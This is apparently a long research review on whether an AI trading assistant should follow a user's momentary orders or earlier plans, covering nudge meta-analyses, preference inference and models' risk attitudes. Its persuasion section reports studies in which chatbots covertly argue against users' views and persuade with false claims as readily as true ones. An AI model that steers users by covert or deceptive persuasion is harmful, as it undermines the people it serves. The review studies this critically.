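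Experiments on short-term stress don't support the assumption that upset people make more mistakes, so they don't justify favoring calm judgments as less noisy. In Parslow and Rose's experiment, the calm participants made about two reversals each, slightly more than the stressed ones. The saver's original plan may also have contained errors, particularly if he made it by ticking one box on a form. An agent that checks his order to sell for mistakes should have checked the plan in the same way when he made it.

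If the saver has become more pessimistic, the agent should first correct any mistake about the odds, as it would for the investor. If he is right that the danger has grown, the agent can reduce his risk under all four answers, although the plan may need to have allowed for this. If he accepts the agent's odds and still wants to sell, pessimism no longer explains his order, and the agent must again decide which of his attitudes to risk to follow.

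## Does steering people away from momentary choices leave them better off?

An agent can influence a user's order without refusing it. When the frightened saver asks to sell everything, it could show him fifteen years of returns instead of last week's, preselect "keep my plan", or remind him what he decided before the crash. Each of these is a nudge, a change in how options are presented that alters choices without removing any option or changing its cost much.

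Nudges appeal to people who distrust momentary preferences but dislike paternalism, because a saver who is nudged not to sell can still sell. But the nudge may not change what he does, or may change it and leave him worse off. Most of the research measures only whether behaviour changed.

### How much nudges change behaviour

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies on subjects from food to finance. In the corrected analysis of 447 effects, the average nudge moved behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations. If you picked one nudged person and one who wasn't nudged at random, the nudged person would come closer to the intended behaviour about 62 per cent of the time. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as a new default (what people get if they do nothing), changed behaviour more than information or reminders did.

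Journals publish successes more readily than failures, so the average effect in published studies is usually too high. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several models of publication bias. The average fell to 0.04, which would lower the 62 per cent to 51. For financial nudges, it fell from 0.23 to zero. Finance was also the only area without evidence that some nudges work better than others, so its average is less likely to mask a few nudges that work.

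It is easy to read too much into the title of that reanalysis. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and his co-authors explain that the data on nudges as a whole neither support an average effect nor rule one out. In finance, though, they found strong evidence against an average effect.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that even this goes too far. The models assume that true effects are spread evenly on both sides of the average. Since 91 per cent of the estimates in the data are positive, an average near zero implies that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. That may be so, but the data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing and a few did a lot. The largest effect in the collection comes from serving cafeteria customers bigger portions, which seems to have little bearing on pensions.

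Two newer and much broader surveys also found that the average depends heavily on the correction. Hu and colleagues combined 14 earlier meta-analyses of nudges, and *Emotion Beyond Bias* summarises their results. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered incentives and training as well as nudges.

| Evidence | Average effect before correction | After correction |
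|---|---|---|
| 447 effects of nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Financial nudges among them | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 14 meta-analyses of nudges | 0.27 | 0.29 or 0.00, depending on the method |
| 269 meta-analyses of nudges and other interventions | 0.17 | 0.06 |

A better way to avoid publication bias is to study a complete set of trials, including the failures. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained all 126 trials run by two large "nudge units" that work with American governments. The trials covered 23 million people, and the researchers compared them with a separate sample of trials from academic journals. In the journal trials, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports a rise of 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute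 about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

An effect of 1.4 percentage points is small but real, and it is probably the best guide to what an agent could achieve with a reminder, because the nudge units mostly sent letters, postcards and emails. DellaVigna and Linos excluded changes to defaults, which can have much larger effects. In the Save More Tomorrow programme, described by Mertens and colleagues, employees agreed in advance to put part of their future pay rises into their pensions, and their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent.

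That soft commitment held even though employees could leave at any time, whereas the soft limits in Heimer and colleagues' experiment mostly failed. A likely reason is that leaving the pension scheme took effort, and nothing on an ordinary working day prompted employees to do it. A default is much weaker when someone badly wants to override it and can do so easily, like the investor who has just lost $900 and is already talking to her agent.

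Even a nudge that works may not reduce the user's total risk. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) considers substitution, where a nudged behaviour displaces a similar one elsewhere, as a reason effects shrink at scale. If an agent talks an investor out of doubling her stake, she could open a betting app instead, and the agent would still record a success.

### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge* says that a good nudge should make choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". This test seems to protect a risk-tolerant user from a cautious developer, because the user's own judgment is the standard.

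The test doesn't specify when the user should judge whether he is better off, and the nudge can produce the later judgment, as in Pettigrew's example of the two novels. If the default is "keep my plan", the saver may come to see himself as a patient investor and be glad. If the default is "move to cash", he may come to see himself as prudent for getting out in time and be just as glad. Both nudges would then pass the test, even though they recommend opposite choices.

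Sunstein replied to this kind of objection in *"Better off, as judged by themselves"* (2018) by dividing nudges according to what the chooser wanted beforehand. Many help people get something they already clearly want, as a GPS device does for a driver who has chosen a destination. Others help people with a lapse of self-control that they acknowledge. Sunstein thinks both groups are large and that the "as judged by themselves" test works well for them. He concedes that the test gives no unique answer when people had no clear preference beforehand, or when the nudge shapes the preference by which they later judge it. In those cases he would investigate people's welfare directly, or look at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively.

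This is a good answer for the investor if she says she hates chasing her losses. But if she set the limit casually and now has no misgivings about dropping it, the agent can't assume that dropping it is a lapse of self-control. Sugden has also doubted that people who admit to unhealthy habits generally want to be steered away from them.

Sunstein's fallback, which relies on what informed people choose, is less useful for risk than for most other subjects. If nearly all informed people choose the cheaper of two identical funds, that is strong evidence that an uninformed person would want it too. But informed people disagree about how much risk to take. Even if 70 per cent of them would hold on to their shares, the agent can't tell whether a particular saver would do the same if informed.

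There is some evidence that nudges rarely make people act against their own preferences. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, but not on whether anyone told them about the nudge. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined studies of disclosure and found that telling people about a nudge had, if anything, a positive effect on behaviour. An agent therefore has little to gain from secrecy. It could tell the saver, "I've put your plan first because you asked me to in March", and the plan would probably appeal to him as much as if it had said nothing.

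### Counting the cost to the person

A few economists have measured whether nudges make people better off, not just whether people respond to them. In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Hunt Allcott and Judd Kessler (2019) studied letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. They asked recipients how much they would pay to keep getting the letters or to stop getting them, and some would have paid to stop. The letters did raise welfare overall, but counting only the energy savings would have overstated the gain about fivefold, because people give up things like time and a warm house to save energy. Similarly, if a saver stays invested through a crash, his balance may recover, but looking only at the balance would leave out the weeks he spent lying awake.

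In *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (2022), Allcott, Daniel Cohen, William Morrison and Dmitry Taubinsky showed that a nudge can do harm even when it moves the average choice in the right direction, because it may move the wrong people. Suppose two savers receive a warning about market crashes. Anna has 80 per cent of her savings in shares, but 60 per cent would suit her best. Ben has 50 per cent, which suits him best. We measure the harm to each as the square of the gap between their actual and ideal percentages, so large mistakes count for much more than small ones.

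| | Anna's gap | Ben's gap | Average gap | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | +20 | 0 | +10 | 400 |
| Only Anna sells 20 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ben sells 20 points | +20 | −20 | 0 | 800 |

In the last two rows the warning has the same average effect and brings the average gap to zero. But in one case it removes all the harm and in the other it doubles it. In general,

average harm = (average gap)² + variance of the gaps

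so a nudge that corrects the average can still make things worse by spreading people further apart. Allcott and his co-authors ran experiments with fuel-economy labels on cars and health labels on sugary drinks. The labels pushed choices in the supposedly better direction, but in their model they may have lowered welfare in this way.

The case in the last row is a realistic concern if an agent warns everyone about risk. Nervous people are likely to pay the most attention to a warning, and many of them already hold too few shares.

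Pension defaults raise a different difficulty. Workers tend to stay at whatever contribution rate their employer preselects, and *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Douglas Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov, 2015) examines several possible reasons. Changing the rate may be a nuisance, in which case a worker who does change it must care quite a lot. People may put it off or not notice. Or the preselected rate may act as an anchor, making nearby rates seem sensible. The best default, the size of the gain and the ambiguity of the answer all depend on which explanation is right, although fairly simple rules for setting the default often come close to the best.

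Anchoring makes it hard to respect the worker's own view, because the default changes that view. An agent that preselects "keep my limit" on Thursday creates the same problem. The investor may accept because she can't be bothered to change it, in which case she probably doesn't care much about doubling her stake. But if she accepts because the preselected answer looks like advice, the agent has learned very little about what she wants.

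### Whose ideals the agent steers towards

In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels studied how people decide which way to steer others' choices. Some participants, the "choice architects", decided which payments other participants could choose between, typically a smaller sum sooner and a larger one later. The choice architects often removed the smaller, earlier payments, even when they could have given advice instead, and they believed they were helping.

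People who removed impatient options from others' choices acted as if they wanted others to live up to the choices they themselves aspired to make. They did not mainly remove the options they had trouble resisting. They also removed impatient options when every payment lay in the future, and the temptation of immediate money cannot justify those removals.

The experiment tested patience, not risk, so extending it to a trading agent is a guess, though a natural one. A developer who admires people who sit calmly through crashes may see the saver's order as panic and the investor's limit as wisdom, while one who admires bold founders may see the reverse. Both would sincerely believe they were correcting mistakes. The laboratory choices of the experiment's choice architects also largely predicted their support for paternalistic policies, so the pattern does not seem to be confined to the laboratory.

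### What happens when people look less often

There is much less evidence on nudges that change risk-taking than on nudges that change saving or food choices. The best-known experiment is Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters's *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (1997). In each round, students could stake part of a small sum on a gamble. They had a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times the stake, and otherwise they lost it. Some students chose a stake every round and saw every result. The others chose one stake for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. On average, the first group staked about half of their money and the second about two-thirds.

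A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a woman feels a loss 1.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, and stakes $1 a round. Taken alone, a round is worth

⅓ × 2.50 − 1.5 × ⅔ × 1 ≈ −0.17

so she refuses. Over three rounds she will lose $3 with a probability of 8/27, and otherwise gain $0.50, $4 or $7.50, with probabilities of 12/27, 6/27 and 1/27. The three rounds together are worth

(12 × 0.50 + 6 × 4 + 1 × 7.50)/27 − 1.5 × (8/27) × 3 ≈ +0.06

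and she accepts. The gamble and her loss aversion are the same, but wins now cancel some of the losses before she sees them. Her chance of seeing a loss falls from 67 to 30 per cent. Economists call the combination of loss aversion and frequent checking *myopic loss aversion*.

Francis Larson, John List and Robert Metcalfe (2016) tested this on professional traders who did not know they were in an experiment. Those given less frequent price updates invested 33 per cent more in risky assets and made 53 per cent more profit. Maya Shaton (2017), in *The Display of Information and Household Investment Behavior*, found that savers in Israel traded less and moved towards riskier funds after the regulator stopped retirement funds from displaying returns over periods shorter than a year.

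The effect doesn't always appear. In *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?* (2017), John Beshears and colleagues made the laboratory task more like real investing, with realistic returns and a delay of several days before the results. Combining the returns then did not change how much people put into shares. I still expect the frequency of updates to matter for someone as anxious as the saver, but an agent's developer shouldn't count on that effect.

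The traders' higher profits don't prove that people are better off when they look less often. A cautious person knowingly gives up average profit for safety, and a strategy with a higher average return will often look good in a study of limited length. The argument is better for the saver, who will live on what his account is worth in fifteen years, because long-run results show him the gamble he is actually taking. This argument doesn't apply to somebody who may need the money next month. It also supports showing the saver long-run results first, but not refusing to show him today's balance when he asks for it.

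Every app has to update at some interval, so a developer cannot stay neutral. Users will tend to be more cautious if they see daily figures than if they see yearly ones, even before anyone has asked them how much risk they want.

### Automated advice

Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a tool closer to an investor's agent. An Indian broker offered it to clients to calculate a better-balanced portfolio from their holdings and let them place the trades. Clients who had held only a few stocks diversified more, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Those who already held more than ten stocks traded more and did no better on average.

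The tool also weakened, but did not eliminate, several habits in all kinds of clients, including the disposition effect and a tendency to buy whatever had recently risen.

For the poorly diversified clients, this is close to the best possible evidence of a real benefit, because they could take less risk without giving up average return. Hardly anyone would object to that, whatever their attitude to risk. The investor with all her money in one company could gain in the same way. But the result only supports spreading her money across many shares, and doesn't show how much of it should be in shares at all. As for the disposition effect, a client who sells fewer winners may have stopped making a mistake or may just have followed the tool. The study measured trades and returns, so it can't distinguish the two.

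### From letters to conversation

The 1.4 points from government mailings may badly underestimate an assistant's influence, because an assistant can find out why the saver is frightened and respond to that, which a form letter can't do.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy. On a 100-point scale, the models shifted people's agreement with a policy by 4.6 points more than champion debaters who had prepared for the task. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus and the fundraisers by 6.6 per cent, compared with people who had chatted about something else.

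The models' advantage came mainly from volume. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited one model to the length and speed of a human's messages, it did no better than the debaters they had coached. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

The effect on opinions also mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. No effect on new donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

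People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people using an assistant for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot, and for eight weeks some people's version covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in support for a specific proposal. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

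The quiet version had few chances to persuade people, since after five weeks only a third of those assigned to it had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40 per cent still never encountered the subject. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds that models show persuasive power in studies but finds no sign of it in the wider world.

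An investment agent can still have considerable influence. The investor raises the subject of risk whenever she places an order, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a chance to discuss it. In another test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Those instructions moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Fading also matters less for a trade than for an opinion, because if the agent persuades the investor for the two minutes it takes to confirm a sale, her shares are sold even if she later changes her mind.

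Other differences suggest less influence. People lose nothing by changing their minds about basic income, and the donors were giving away pennies they had only just received. The investor has $9,100 at stake and a strong wish to win back what she lost, and she will see next week whether the agent's prediction was right. We also don't know whether political arguments change attitudes like risk preferences. If an agent persuades her that a rebound is unlikely, it has changed her beliefs about the odds but perhaps not her risk preference.

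Both studies also measured how far people moved in a direction the researchers had assigned, but they don't show whether anyone was better off as a result. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. That is a sensible distinction for an agent to respect, but an agent can still present so many true claims that it wears somebody down without deceiving them.

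If the investor cancels her order after the agent has sent her thirty reasons to, her agreement is poor evidence that the order was a mistake. She might have abandoned the limit she set on Sunday just as readily if the agent had argued the other way. An agent meant to find out what she wants, rather than to persuade her, would do better to tell her what she has lost, what she could still lose and what she decided on Sunday, without arguing further.

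## Can an assistant tell a settled preference from a passing one?

An agent that gives more weight to a user's settled preferences has to work out which ones those are. Suppose the investor's agent finds that she has doubled her stake after each of her last four losing weeks. Two descriptions of her fit the record:

- She likes risk and acts on what she wants, so she doubles the stake.
- She dislikes risk but chases her losses, so she doubles the stake.

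The orders express her settled preference if the first description is right, and are a repeated mistake if the second is. Both descriptions will still fit her behavior if she doubles again after a fifth losing week.

### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result about this problem. They divide a person into a *reward function*, which is how much she values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which is how she turns those values into behaviour, biases included. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person values. Watching her for longer doesn't help, since the result holds even for an observer who already knows what she would do in every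 situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't identify the investor's preferences by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour, as scientists usually do when many explanations fit, because some of the simplest are absurd. One is that she values nothing and just happens to act as she does. Another is that she always does the opposite of what she wants. A third is that she wants exactly what she does at every moment, which is roughly how an agent that always follows the latest order treats her.

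The agent can also take a sensible account of her values and biases and reverse both what she wants and how she pursues it. The reversed account explains the same behaviour and is about as long. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that sensible accounts are longer than the absurd ones, because they have to specify when each bias affects her and by how much.

To choose between explanations, an agent needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people probably value and what counts as a mistake. It can't get these from observation alone. People share many of them, which is why a friend might recognize the investor's loss chasing at once. An agent can still learn about preferences, but its designers have to decide what it will treat as an error.

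Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because what she says is also behaviour. If she says "I hate chasing my losses", the agent has to assume that she is sincere and right about herself. That is usually reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgments of their own values can change even with the order of the questions.

### What added assumptions make possible

A few assumptions about typical errors can change what an agent concludes about someone's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that considers many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how strongly immediate rewards tempt them and how randomly they choose. Some foresee that they will give in to temptation and some don't. The program calculates how likely each person would have been to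 make the choices it observed.

In one example, a man eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On his way to the café, he takes a long route that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A program that ignored temptation would infer that he prefers doughnuts. One that accounts for temptation gives a 0.59 probability that he prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent also thought he preferred the café.

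The walker's detour is a useful clue because he went out of his way to avoid a choice he expected to make otherwise. An investor does something similar if she deletes her trading app the night before a company reports its results. But the walker might instead have been heading to a noodle shop that he didn't know was closed. When Evans and colleagues didn't tell people what the walker knew, people attributed his route to false beliefs more often than to temptation.

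The program covers temptation and false beliefs but not loss chasing, which a designer would have to add. Suppose the designer of the investor's agent considers three kinds of user, with these invented figures:

| Kind of user | Chance of a bold order after a losing week | Chance after a winning week |
|---|---|---|
| Likes risk | 60% | 60% |
| Dislikes risk but chases losses | 60% | 10% |
| Sincerely values winning back what she lost | 60% | 10% |

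Consider only the first two at first, and suppose they are equally likely. Another bold order after a loss tells the agent nothing, because both would place it equally often. Three winning weeks without a bold order tell it a lot:

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.4³) ≈ 0.92

The agent can now be 92 per cent confident that she isn't someone who simply likes risk. But the second and third users behave identically, so the agent can't tell them apart however much trading data it has. If the designer leaves out the third row, the agent will classify her behaviour as chasing because it has no other explanation for it.

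Even with the usual formulas, two explanations can fit the same choices equally well. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) points out that gambles involving only losses can't separate loss aversion from *decisiveness*, which is how reliably someone picks the option she values more. The investor's Thursday choice is a gamble of this kind if she measures gains and losses from $10,000. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, the value of doubling is then about 147 higher than the value of selling. If she minded losses half as much, the gap would be about 73, but she would double just as often if she were also twice as decisive. To separate the two explanations, the agent needs to see her make a choice in which she could gain as well as lose.

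Choices with uncertain outcomes can be especially informative. If one fund is certain to beat another, nearly everyone will choose it, and the assistant will learn nothing about their attitude to risk. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a related result for yes-or-no decisions in which a person weighs one kind of mistake against another. Greater uncertainty makes it easier to identify how the person weighs them, and can allow exact identification even when the person chooses imperfectly.

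### Asking, testing and watching

Clatterbuck and colleagues judge each source of evidence by its *reliability* (whether it gives consistent results) and its *validity* (whether it measures risk attitudes and not something else).

Lottery questions are a poor way to measure risk preferences. People choose more cautiously when they will really receive the money than when the question is hypothetical, and in one well-known experiment they became more cautious at higher stakes only when the money was real. Different methods can also give different answers about which of two people is more cautious. An assistant that asks a new user to choose between imaginary gambles will probably get worse answers than a laboratory would, since laboratories usually pay out at least one choice.

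Asking people directly works better. As Clatterbuck and colleagues recount, economists asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks in general. The answers were a fairly reliable guide to people's risk-taking and helped predict their choices in experiments with real payoffs. People's answers about different parts of life, such as driving, health and money, correlated at about 0.5. A single underlying trait could explain about 60 per cent of the variation, so someone could easily take risks when driving but be cautious with money.

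A newer study found a similar difference between the two kinds of question. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) asked 254 people to describe two risky dilemmas from their own lives, such as whether to change career. Each person then compared advice from a relatively bold AI model with advice from a relatively cautious one. Answers to a 30-question survey about risk-taking predicted which advice people preferred, but their choices between lotteries did not, even though some participants were paid according to those choices. However, people may enjoy bold advice without wanting an agent to act on it.

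A record of past choices shows what a user did in the kind of situation the agent will face, but it usually leaves out which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest combining the record with questions such as "How satisfied were you with that trade?"

But people aren't always good at explaining their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people which of two imaginary emails they would rather have AI help with. On average, participants ranked urgency as the most important reason, but it didn't predict their choices at all. The effort of writing the email predicted them best. A system that weighted the reasons by participants' rankings guessed 57.7 per cent of choices correctly, fewer than one that weighted them all equally (58.9 per cent) or one that used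 weights from their behaviour (61.3 per cent).

The contrast is smaller than it sounds, with average ranks of 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, and the study wasn't about risk. But it suggests an important difference between an agent asking the investor how much risk she usually likes and asking why she wants to double her stake today. She may know the first roughly and still be wrong about the second, so she may give the wrong answer to "Are you chasing your losses?"

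### Broad classes and repeated questions

Because the evidence is so noisy, Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend starting with broad classes. A user rates her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the answer puts her in one of five groups. In their example, a travel agent gets someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. The assistant then makes small adjustments for each subject separately, so that a preference for tight connections doesn't affect how it handles her pension. They predict, but haven't tested, that this will work better than learning alone, because a very detailed model would fit the noise in the evidence as well as the user's preferences.

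I think they are right about the starting point, but one of their adjustments is risky. They suggest the agent could move a user to another class if her behaviour clashes strongly with her self-description. If the investor calls herself cautious and then doubles her stake after every loss, the agent might reclassify her as bold, treating her behaviour over a series of bad days as her settled risk preference.

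Self-descriptions can shift too. Guiso and colleagues found that Italian bank clients described their attitudes to risk differently after the financial crash. An agent that asks the saver for a score during a crash may record his fear as a permanent trait.

Asking at different times helps with this. Suppose the investor scores her willingness to take risks as 3 on an ordinary day and 7 after a loss, and that her answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5. The difference between two single answers has a standard error of about 2.1, so a gap of 4 could be noise. With five answers from ordinary days and five from after losses, the standard error falls to about 0.95, and a gap of 4 almost certainly isn't noise.

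The agent would then know that her boldness comes and goes with her losses. But if it returns after every loss, it is in one sense a lasting part of her character, even though each episode passes. Knowing the pattern helps the agent predict her orders, but not decide whether to follow the 3 or the 7.

### What language models infer about people

An assistant built on a language model might try to infer a user's risk preference from what it knows about them. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that models did this reasonably well in simple tasks and worse in complex ones. The tests used invented personas rather than real people. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tested two small models on 400 personas written by another language model.

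In the simplest test, one of the models classed 94.5 per cent of the female characters as risk-averse, compared with 24.5 per cent of the male characters. Liu and colleagues note that the direction of the difference matches earlier research on real people. The characters had no actual risk preferences, so the test can't show whether the model classed them correctly, but an agent that sorted real users so sharply by sex would misjudge many of them. When the researchers fitted prospect theory to choices the models made while playing the characters, the differences between men and women disappeared.

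They then trained the models on statements that matched each character's attitude to risk, to try to improve them. In the published version, this improved the parameters related to losses. But in the earlier version, the training labels came from the first test, so the training taught models to act more consistently on their own first guesses about each character.

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, could predict real participants' choices between lotteries from their age, sex, education and income. Both models predicted more caution than people showed, though o1-mini came closer. The models are old by now, but age and income are unlikely to reveal much about a person's attitude to risk, and they can't show whether that person is having a bad day.

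A user's statements and choices over time should be more informative. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to separate a person's lasting traits from the details of a particular conversation. The system takes the person's past choices between two AI responses and matches each choice to one of a shared set of traits. It then combines the person's traits with the new conversation to predict which response they will choose next.

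On two collections of real people's ratings, the system was right between 57 and 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In one comparison, it scored 59.4 per cent on the first collection and 66.1 per cent on the second, while a model with no information about the person scored 56.3 and 64.4 per cent. It performed better than two rival methods when the new conversation was unlike the old ones. However, it separates a person's preferences from the effects of the topic but not from those of a passing mood, and the ratings were of chat responses in general. A gain of two or three points is also a weak basis for refusing an order.

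### Detecting fear

An agent could look for signs of distress in a user's messages, voice or heart rate. But if distress were rare, even a fairly accurate detector's warnings would often be wrong. Suppose that users are seriously upset when they place 50 of every 1,000 orders. A detector that catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest will produce 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about 70 per cent of its warnings will be false.

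Even after a correct warning, the agent would have to find out what caused the fear, since the saver may have a good reason to be afraid.

Trying to tell settled preferences from passing ones also puts users' privacy at risk. Zhang and colleagues warn that even a system trained only on ratings may pick up health conditions or political beliefs that a user never meant to disclose, and that somebody could use its profiles to write messages that exploit individual weaknesses. A record of when a person trades in a panic would be especially valuable to a broker that earns a fee on every trade. Keeping such data on the user's own device can reduce the danger. An assistant can also learn a good deal without monitoring anyone's feelings, for example by checking whether the user's shares have just fallen 9 per cent.

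### The assistant's own attitude to risk

Language models show risk attitudes, which could affect how they interpret an ambiguous instruction. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six models and 100 people on flying a drone, sorting hospital patients and investing money. They first asked how dangerous each situation was and then what to do, which separates beliefs from attitudes to risk. Five of the six models kept almost the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models' attitudes also varied less than people's, so choosing a different model may not be enough to suit an unusually bold or cautious user.

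Training can make a model more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk preferences of 50 models and then trained some of them further to be harmless, helpful and honest. A 10 per cent rise in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 per cent. The extra caution persisted even when the researchers told the models to be bolder.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, found instructions more effective, at least on a questionnaire. One small Llama model scored 25.6 for risk tolerance without special instructions, 42.2 when told to be aggressive and 14.7 when told to be cautious. But instructions gave only rough control, and further training on examples of the desired choices worked more consistently. Telling an agent that a user is "fairly cautious" may therefore make it more cautious without matching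 the user's level of caution.

It may also make the agent cautious where caution doesn't help. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, however you feel about risk. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that the average bid fell from 2.67 below that value to 4.71 below it when models were told to be risk-averse. When told to seek risk, Claude bid 8.40 too much on average.

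These experiments don't test how models judge other people's orders. Still, a model trained to be cautious might treat the investor's order as a lapse and the saver's as good sense. Developers could check for this by giving an agent pairs of cases with the same evidence about the user's state, where the user departs from a plan to take more risk in one case and less in the other.

### Helping the user reflect

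An assistant can help the user work out what she wants instead of guessing which of her preferences is settled. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that does this through conversation. It shows the user examples of an AI agent's behaviour and asks her to critique them. It then guesses which features matter to her, suggests others she might have overlooked, and asks her to respond. A language model uses the whole conversation to judge new cases on her behalf.

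Blair and colleagues tested reflective questions with 30 people. Twenty-one judged whether a character picking apples in a simple game was behaving respectfully, and the other nine decided whom a self-driving car should endanger. Accuracy was higher with the reflective questions than without them, at 68 versus 59 per cent in the first study and 65 versus 53 per cent in the second. But in the second study, an ordinary statistical model reached 79 per cent once it had 30 examples from each person. Reflection seems most useful when an agent has little data and people differ widely. This is often true of risk preferences, although neither study was about them.

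The system's suggestions also changed some people's views. Participants judged the test cases after the conversation, so part of the improvement may have come from people moving towards the system's ideas. This gives an agent that earns approval by matching its user's judgments another opportunity to shape them.

The investor's agent could use the method on Sunday, when it asks her which events would justify reconsidering her limit. To influence her less, it should let her answer before it suggests anything she may have missed, and record what she says before and after its suggestions.

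## What rules could an assistant follow, and what are current assistants told to do?

Even with a good record of what the investor wanted on Sunday, her agent needs a rule for what to do when she contradicts it on Thursday. The companies that make AI assistants have already written some rules for such conflicts.

### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under its rules, when two instructions from the same user conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. An agent following only this rule would drop the investor's limit and double her stake.

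But OpenAI also wants the assistant to speak up when a request seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals. In one example, a user who has been saving for a house plans to quit her job tomorrow and wants help with a resignation letter. The assistant should remind her of the house and suggest alternatives before drafting anything. OpenAI counts writing the letter straight away as a violation. Once she understands the concern, the assistant should respect her decision rather than keep arguing, because the reminder is meant to clear up misunderstandings, not to persuade her.

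This guidance has the lowest level of authority in the document, so a user can override it without saying so. If the investor ignores every reminder, her agent might reasonably stop giving them, and she would then get none when she most needed one.

A much firmer rule covers signs of mania. In the example, someone who has not slept for two nights asks for the cheapest flights to Iceland tomorrow, to "connect the final dots". Instead of listing flights, the assistant should encourage the user to rest and talk to a professional or a loved one. Users cannot switch this rule off. It works like a competence threshold, which a saver who was only frightened would normally pass.

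For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the user and the assistant to agree in advance on what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must ask. The assistant must then stay within those terms, even if it thinks breaking them would be better for the user. But the user can change the terms, so the investor's limit would restrain her agent only until she changed it. Adding "ignore me if I try to change this" would not seem to help, since Thursday's order would replace that instruction too. However, a developer's instructions outrank a user's, so a trading company could offer binding limits by building them into its product.

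The document mostly addresses attitudes to risk indirectly. If a user's wishes are unclear, the assistant should generally assume that they resemble those of an average, reasonable person. Applied to risk, this would mean assuming that a stranger has an average attitude, whereas Buchak would assume the most cautious reasonable one. OpenAI also tells agents to err on the side of caution when they are unsure of a user's goals, but this means avoiding irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. Such an agent could still buy very risky shares if it had checked that the user wanted them.

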